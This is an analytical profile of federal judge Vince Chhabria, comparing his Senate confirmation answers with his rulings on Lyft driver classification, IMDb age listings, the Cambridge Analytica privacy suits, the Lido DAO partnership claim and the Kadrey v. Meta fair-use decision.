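| Grassley | May judges use foreign law to interpret the Constitution? | He would not, unless a higher court required it | Yes |
| Grassley | Which "right-wing distortions" of the Constitution need countering? | He did not know what the phrase meant and knew of none | Barely |
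| Cruz | Can Congress use its power over interstate commerce to regulate non-economic activity? | Precedent had not ruled it out, and Justice Antonin Scalia had thought it sometimes could | Mostly |
| Cruz | Should judges interpret the Constitution by its original meaning? | The Supreme Court gives original public understanding a critical role, and he would follow precedent | In part |
| Cruz | Will public universities still need racial preferences in 15 years? | He described the Court's earlier rulings and promised to follow precedent | No |

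### How he said he would judge

Chhabria was much more forthcoming about how he would work. At the hearing he promised to leave out of his rulings any opinion the case did not call for and to apply the law "as narrowly as possible." He repeated that phrase in his written answers to both senators. He also told Grassley that judges should be modest, meaning that they should not assume they know the right answer or reach a final decision before both sides have finished.

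He set out the steps most fully in answering Grassley's question about when a court should strike down an Act of Congress. He would first check whether the court had jurisdiction, and dismiss the case if it did not. He would then look for a way to decide the case without ruling on the statute's constitutionality. If he found none, he would test the statute against the Constitution, presuming it valid and giving that presumption more weight where the text and precedent were unclear. By contrast, the city had conceded a jurisdictional point in the Catholic League case, the plaintiffs' standing to sue. A judge who follows these steps will sometimes leave an important question undecided, even when both sides want a ruling on it.

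Cruz asked Chhabria which justice's judicial philosophy was closest to his own. Chhabria named two justices whose working habits he admired. He hoped to emulate Justice Breyer's open-mindedness, hard work and passion for the law. He called Chief Justice Rehnquist "the ultimate straight shooter", who decided cases impartially, worked quickly and wrote short opinions "that said no more than necessary". He wanted to emulate those qualities "above all". Breyer was generally one of the Court's liberals and Rehnquist one of its conservatives, so readers can infer little from the pairing about how Chhabria would interpret the Constitution. They can, however, judge his own opinions by the qualities he praised in Rehnquist.

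The Senate's debate left open whether Chhabria, as a judge, would set aside the causes he had argued for and whether he would decide only what each case required. Cases without a controlling precedent are the best test of the first question, because in them he could not simply follow a higher court. To test the second, a reader can take any passage in one of his opinions and ask whether the result would have been the same without it.

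## Technology cases before Kadrey v. Meta, 2014 to 2025

Chhabria's best-known technology rulings are not representative of his work, which also includes sentencing criminal defendants and, since 2016, overseeing the federal lawsuits that blame the weedkiller Roundup for cancer. The technology cases drew attention because they involved famous companies or new kinds of business, and a judge may write more expansively when he expects many people to read the ruling. They are still worth reading closely because several raised questions that no higher court had settled, and two involved subjects close to ones he had argued for San Francisco.

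### Lyft's drivers

Patrick Cotter drove for the ride-hailing company Lyft for about four months, giving 173 rides while keeping his job at Facebook. Alejandra Maciel drove for six weeks, until Lyft dropped her because her average rating of 4.54 stars out of five put her in the bottom 5 per cent of drivers. They sued, arguing that Lyft should have treated them as employees instead of independent contractors. In California, employees are entitled to the minimum wage, overtime and repayment of work expenses, which for a driver means petrol and wear on the car, while contractors get almost none of this.

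In *Cotter v. Lyft, Inc.* (2015), Chhabria denied both sides' motions for summary judgment on whether Lyft's drivers were employees. California law presumed that a worker was an employee unless the company proved otherwise. The most important factor was whether the company had the right to control how the worker did the job, even if it seldom used that right. Lyft's drivers chose their own hours, but Lyft told them to wash their cars weekly and greet passengers with a fist bump, and it could terminate them for any reason or none.

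The secondary factors were mixed. Driving took no special skill and Lyft could not exist without drivers, which suggested that the drivers were employees, but they had accepted terms that described them as contractors. Because reasonable jurors could disagree, a jury had to decide.

The tests for distinguishing employees from contractors fitted Lyft drivers badly because courts had built them around two kinds of worker. One was an employee with a supervisor, regular hours and a single main income, and the other was a skilled tradesman who had several clients and could negotiate a price. Lyft drivers resembled neither, and Chhabria wrote that the jury would be "handed a square peg and asked to choose between two round holes". He suggested that drivers who worked long hours might be employees and the rest contractors, or that drivers might need a new legal category, but the outcome of the case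 did not depend on either suggestion.

The drivers' lawsuit against Lyft never reached a jury. The two sides agreed to a settlement in which Lyft would pay $12.25 million and give drivers some protection against being dropped, but keep them as contractors. Chhabria rejected it in his *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2016), mainly because the drivers' lawyers had made an error in their calculations.

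The lawyers had valued the expenses claim at $64 million by multiplying the miles driven by the IRS mileage rate. But their mileage figures stopped in June 2015, while the settlement would make drivers give up claims up to the date of preliminary approval, in 2016. Lyft was growing so fast that the miles had roughly doubled by mid-February 2016, which raised the claim's value to $126 million, but the settlement amount had not changed.

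| | Lawyers' estimate | Corrected to February 2016 | Revised deal, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum expenses claim | $64 million | $126 million | $156 million |
| Settlement | $12.25 million | $12.25 million | $27 million |
| Settlement as share of claim | 19.1% | 9.7% | 17.3% |

The $156 million comes from midpage's *Cotter v. Lyft, Inc*, a legal research site's summary of the June ruling.

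Chhabria used slightly different percentages, writing that the lawyers thought they were getting 17.36 per cent of the expenses claim and had really got at most 8.82 per cent. But the 17.36 per cent figure is $12.25 million divided by $70.58 million, the lawyers' estimate for all the claims together, including overtime, tips and penalties. He then told the parties that a new deal had to reach roughly 17 per cent of the expenses claim alone. If he had used the true starting share of 19.1 per cent, the minimum would have been close to $30 million. This apparent slip favoured Lyft, but it doesn't make the final settlement unfair, because no law required him to hold the parties to their original ratio.

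Chhabria also called the lawyers' treatment of civil penalties arbitrary. California lets workers sue for these penalties on the state's behalf, and the state keeps 75 per cent. The lawyers estimated the penalties at a third of the damages, excluded the state's share, and then set aside only $122,250, under 1 per cent of the settlement. He also thought the 755 full-time drivers, out of about 150,000 drivers, deserved a much larger premium because their case was stronger.

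Jon Weinberg, a Harvard law student writing on the labour blog OnLabor, compared the average payment of $56.14 per driver with the roughly $835 that employee status would have been worth.

The Teamsters, a union trying to organise Lyft drivers, wanted Chhabria to reject any settlement that left the drivers as contractors. He refused, writing that the union's arguments were good but belonged with legislators and regulators, and that his task was to compare the settlement with the drivers' chances at trial. A jury might be reluctant to find that Lyft employed people like Cotter, who described his driving as a hobby. The settlement also left drivers free to sue over their status in future.

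The revised $27 million settlement included $1 million for the penalties. The drivers' lawyers agreed to take no more than they would have received from the first deal, according to Courthouse News, so their share fell from 30 per cent to 14. Chhabria gave final approval in March 2017 but cautioned that the agreement was "not perfect" and that the drivers' status remained uncertain, Fortune (2017) reported. By then, 94,440 of about 202,500 eligible drivers had filed claims, according to his *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement Agreement* (2017). After fees, costs and the state's share, the drivers who had filed would get an average of roughly $235 each.

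He struck out one term that both sides wanted, an injunction against future suits over the same claims. He reasoned that any later court could decide for itself whether the settlement barred a suit, so he did not need to. This was consistent with the restraint he had promised the Senate. He showed less restraint in the June 2016 ruling, where he argued that judges in general should examine settlements carefully at the preliminary stage instead of giving them a quick look, although this settlement passed the stricter review and would have passed the looser one too. Federal rule-makers also moved toward closer preliminary review in 2018.

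As the title of an article on the legal news site Mondaq put it, the settlement "dodges the issue of driver classification", but a judge reviewing a settlement can only accept or reject what the parties bring him. In 2018 the California Supreme Court adopted a simpler test that made it much harder to classify workers as contractors, and the legislature wrote it into statute the next year. In April 2020, in another suit against Lyft, Chhabria wrote that the new law clearly made drivers employees, but he denied the emergency order they wanted and sent their own claims to arbitration. That November voters passed Proposition 22, which made app-based drivers contractors with some guaranteed benefits, similar to the new category he had suggested in 2015. The California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

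Chhabria had sued employers over unpaid wages on the city's behalf. In *Cotter* he plainly sympathised with drivers who depended on Lyft for a living, but he denied them summary judgment and rejected a union's main demand. He also refused to let Lyft settle cheaply. A judge who favoured the side he used to represent would probably have given the drivers more.

### Actors' ages on IMDb

IMDb runs a free public database of films and the people who make them, and IMDbPro, a paid service where actors post profiles for casting directors. A California law that took effect in January 2017 required IMDb to remove a paying subscriber's age from both on request. The Screen Actors Guild, the actors' union, had sponsored the law to reduce age discrimination. IMDb sued under the First Amendment.

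Chhabria blocked California's law restricting IMDb's publication of ages in a three-page *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2017), then struck it down in *IMDb.com, Inc. v. Harris* (2018). He first had to decide how strictly to review it. California argued that the law only regulated IMDb's contracts with subscribers, but it also covered ages supplied by the public. The listings also weren't commercial speech, which gets less protection, because a fact on a free page does not propose a sale. The union argued that publishing ages "facilitates" discrimination. Chhabria answered that this theory would let a state ban almost any fact that somebody might misuse.

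The law therefore faced strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Fighting age discrimination was a compelling interest. But California had not shown that it had tried or even explored other measures, such as stronger enforcement of its discrimination laws, before turning to censorship. The law also covered too little, because every other source could still publish the same ages, and too much, because it protected people under 40, whom age discrimination law does not cover.

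The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business legal group, wrote that Chhabria had "appropriately" rejected the commercial speech argument. The state and the union objected to his handling of evidence. In his first order, he had faulted California for offering no evidence that the law would reduce discrimination. When the state and the union then asked to obtain documents from IMDb and question it under oath, he refused, calling some of the requests "disturbing" and "an abuse of power".

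In 2018, Chhabria assumed that ages on IMDb did contribute to discrimination but ruled against the state because it had skipped less drastic remedies. He had also demanded proof from the state while refusing its requests for IMDb's files. That looks unfair, but the files could not have changed the state's failure to try those remedies. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld both the ruling and the refusal in *imdb.com Inc v. Xavier Becerra* (Bade, 2020), finding that none of the requests would have affected the outcome.

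As a city lawyer, Chhabria had defended San Francisco's cell phone warnings against a First Amendment challenge, and in the IMDb case he ruled for a company that brought one. But the laws differed. San Francisco had required shops to provide information, which courts often allow, while California had barred a website from publishing true facts, which they rarely allow. Precedent strongly favored IMDb, so the ruling shows little more than that he followed it.

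The 2018 opinion contains the clearest lapse from narrow reasoning in these cases. After writing that the law's flaws were "more than enough to strike it down", Chhabria added that "one final point bears mention". He wrote that the defendants had misunderstood the problem, which was at root sexism and not ageism, because Hollywood was happy to cast older men but discriminated against older women. He may well have been right, and the legislature's own materials supported him, but by his own account he did not need the point to decide the case.

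### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan released a personality quiz on Facebook. About 300,000 people installed it, but Kogan gathered data on roughly 87 million because Facebook let apps collect information about their users' friends as well. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, used the data to target messages in the 2016 presidential campaign. After this became public in 2018, users sued across the country, and a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Chhabria.

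Facebook asked Chhabria to dismiss all the claims. Its boldest argument was that people give up all privacy in whatever they share with friends online, even if Facebook has expressly promised to keep it private. Chhabria wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 20* (2019) that this "could not be more wrong", and that someone who shares a photograph or a message with a limited audience keeps a privacy interest in it against everyone else.

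Facebook also argued that the users had no standing because none had suffered identity theft or any other tangible loss. Chhabria held that the law has long treated an invasion of privacy as an injury in itself. He had told the Senate that he would always check jurisdiction first, but here he discussed privacy before standing. That sequence makes sense because users with no privacy interest could hardly have claimed a privacy injury.

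He found the argument about consent harder. His sympathies on this point seem to have been with the users, but California law required him to assume that they had read and accepted Facebook's terms, even if they hadn't. From about 2009 to 2015, those terms disclosed that apps could collect data through friends. People who joined in that period therefore could not sue over that practice, while those who had joined earlier could. Most of the case survived. Both groups could pursue claims that Facebook had secretly kept sharing friends' data with favoured apps after promising to stop, had traded data with business partners, and had done nothing to prevent misuse.

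The complaint had 1,442 paragraphs over 414 pages. Chhabria ruled on the allegations he considered central and put the other claims on hold, which kept the case moving but left many questions undecided.

Meta, formerly Facebook, agreed in 2022 to pay $725 million to settle the case. Chhabria approved the settlement in October 2023, the Ninth Circuit upheld it early in 2025, and payments to users began later that year. His view of standing may now need some qualification. In August 2025, in a suit against Microsoft over software that recorded visits to a pet-supply website, the Ninth Circuit held that a privacy plaintiff must show a harm similar to one the common law recognised. The Facebook users would probably still have standing, because they complained about the disclosure of private messages and photographs.

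After the settlement, a dispute continued over how Facebook and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, had behaved. The users' lawyers sought about $2.05 million for the cost of getting evidence that Facebook should have handed over and of pursuing sanctions, according to the ABA Journal's *More than $2M in sanctions sought against Gibson Dunn and Facebook*. On February 9, 2023, Chhabria awarded $925,078.51, a little under half, and made client and firm jointly liable. MediaPost's *Facebook Hit With $1 Million Fine For Misconduct In Litigation* quotes his finding of a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the users until they settled for less. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that he called the sum "loose change" for Facebook and Gibson Dunn and hoped it would make them behave "more honorably".

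Gibson Dunn had represented business groups against San Francisco's health care ordinance when Chhabria was defending it. That history is weak evidence of a grudge, because big law firms routinely oppose government lawyers and he gave the users less than half of what they asked for.

A better criticism of Chhabria is that he addressed people outside the case. The *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* opens by describing a wealthy client and a powerful firm and calls their conduct "not uncommon in our court system". Swift's commentary for the legal news service MLex, *In issuing blunt sanctions order to Meta* (2023), argued that Chhabria was addressing the technology industry's lawyers generally. Sanctions are partly meant to deter others, so a judge has more reason to speak broadly in a sanctions order than in a ruling on a statute. Still, he could have imposed the same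 penalty without commenting on the court system.

### A crypto organisation and a recycled phone number

*Samuels v. Lido DAO*, decided in November 2024, depended on much older law. Owners of the cryptocurrency ether can earn rewards by committing it to help run the Ethereum network. Lido pools owners' ether, commits it for them and keeps a share of the rewards. People who hold Lido's tokens vote on its decisions, and no conventional company runs it. This arrangement is known as a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Andrew Samuels bought some of the tokens on an exchange and lost money. He sued Lido and four investment firms that held tokens, alleging that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered.

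The firms could be liable only if Lido was a partnership and they were partners in it. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they meant to be, and each is personally liable for the partnership's debts. Chhabria held that Samuels had alleged enough for Lido to count as a partnership. He let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly proceed because they had allegedly taken part in running it. He dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it did much beyond investing.

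Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, called the ruling a huge blow to decentralised governance and warned that even posting in a DAO's forum might now make a member liable. His warning goes further than the ruling. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the dismissal of Robot Ventures suggests holding tokens is not enough to make someone liable. A federal judge in San Diego had also treated a DAO as a possible partnership in 2023. Still, the decision left small token holders unsure how much participation was safe, and Chhabria did not try to set a general rule.

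In *Nunes v. Twitter* (2016), the plaintiff had a phone number whose previous owner had signed up for Twitter's text alerts, and the alerts kept coming. Federal law prohibited automated texts without the consent of the "called party". Chhabria held that this meant the person who actually received the text, not, as Twitter argued, the person it intended to reach. He also rejected Twitter's claim to immunity under Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, because Nunes objected to receiving the texts, not to their content. In 2021 the Supreme Court adopted a much narrower definition of an automatic dialling system in a case against Facebook, so a similar suit would be far harder to win today.

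### Current work and Kadrey v. Meta

Chhabria turned 57 in November 2026 and remains an active district court judge. He also teaches, and Harvard and Stanford law schools have both listed him on their faculty pages.

On June 25, 2025, Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta's use of 13 authors' books to train its language models was fair use, because on the record before him the authors had not shown that the training harmed the market for their work. He wrote that the ruling did not make such training lawful in general. He also discussed at length how AI models could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, an argument these authors had barely made. That discussion can be read as useful guidance for later litigants on a question certain to return, or as an opinion the case did not need.
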